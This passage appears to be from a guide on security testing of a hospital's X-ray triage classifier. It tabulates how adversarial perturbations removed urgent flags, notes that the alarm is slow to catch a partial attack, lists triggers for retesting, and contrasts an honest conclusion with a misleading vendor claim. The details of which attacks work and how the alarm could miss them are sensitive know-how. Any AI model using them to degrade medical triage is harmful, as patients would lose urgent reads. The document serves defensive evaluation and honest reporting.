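| Perturbation | Grey levels | Urgent flags lost, of 200 | 95% interval | New urgent flags, of 1,800 |
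|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled control | 4 | 12 (6%) | 3–10% | 14 |
| Built on the substitute | 4 | 22 (11%) | 7–16% | Fewer than 11 |
| Built from photographs, real weights | 2 | 38 (19%) | 14–25% | Fewer than 11 |
| Built from photographs, real weights | 4 | 96 (48%) | 41–55% | Fewer than 11 |
| Built from the hospital's X-rays, real weights | 4 | 158 (79%) | 73–84% | Fewer than 11 |

The service fails because even the attack built without the weights exceeded the pass mark. At 4 grey levels, the photograph attack had a fooling rate of only about 5%, but it removed nearly half of the urgent flags.

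The results also show a weakness in the alarm, which was designed for an attack that removes every urgent flag. With the photograph-based perturbation, the classifier would still mark about 5% of X-rays urgent. At 300 X-rays a day, the alarm would take about two weeks on average to go off, because it requires 100 X-rays in a row without an urgent flag. An alarm based on the daily share of urgent flags would detect the drop sooner.

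The report should also list the changes that would make a new test necessary:

- The vendor retrains the classifier or changes how the service processes images.
- The hospital installs a new X-ray machine or starts using the service at another site.
- The hospital lets the service close "not urgent" cases without a reading.
- Someone leaks the weights, or researchers publish a stronger attack.
- A year has passed. FDA recommends security testing at regular intervals and gives annual testing as an example.

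Retraining changes the weights that perturbations exploit, so fooling rates measured before retraining no longer describe the product. However, FDA lists a change to an algorithm as unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's architecture and connections stay the same, and it recommends less paperwork for such changes. That makes sense for encryption and passwords, which retraining doesn't touch.

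### Two conclusions from the same test

The test supports this conclusion:

> Version 3.2 is vulnerable to an intruder who has its weights and can add a fixed pattern to X-rays before they reach the archive. A pattern built from photographs, which changed no pixel by more than 4 grey levels, removed 96 of 200 urgent flags at this hospital (48%, 95% interval 41–55%). The control removed 12. A pattern built from the hospital's own X-rays removed 158. A pattern built using one substitute model removed 22, which is not clearly more than the control. The test did not cover perturbations computed for each image.

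A vendor might prefer this one:

> In independent testing on 2,000 patients, adversarial perturbations changed fewer than 2% of the classifier's answers. The service is robust to adversarial attack and meets FDA and EU cybersecurity requirements.

The figure in the vendor's version is accurate for the attack built on the substitute model, which changed at most 32 of 2,000 answers. But it is a fooling rate, the share of all answers that changed, so it understates the loss of urgent flags. The vendor also chose the weakest attack and left out the two built with the real weights.

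Even if every attack had done no better than the control, the vendor could claim only that these perturbations, at up to 4 grey levels, had no measurable effect on version 3.2 at one hospital. "Robust to adversarial attack" would be too broad a claim, because nobody tested what happens when a clinic computes a new perturbation for each X-ray.

The test does not support the claim about regulators. Neither FDA nor the EU has set a maximum fooling rate for products, and FDA judges the security of the whole device, including its updates, access controls and software components. The vendor could truthfully say that it had submitted the full report to FDA, along with its plan for fixing the weakness.
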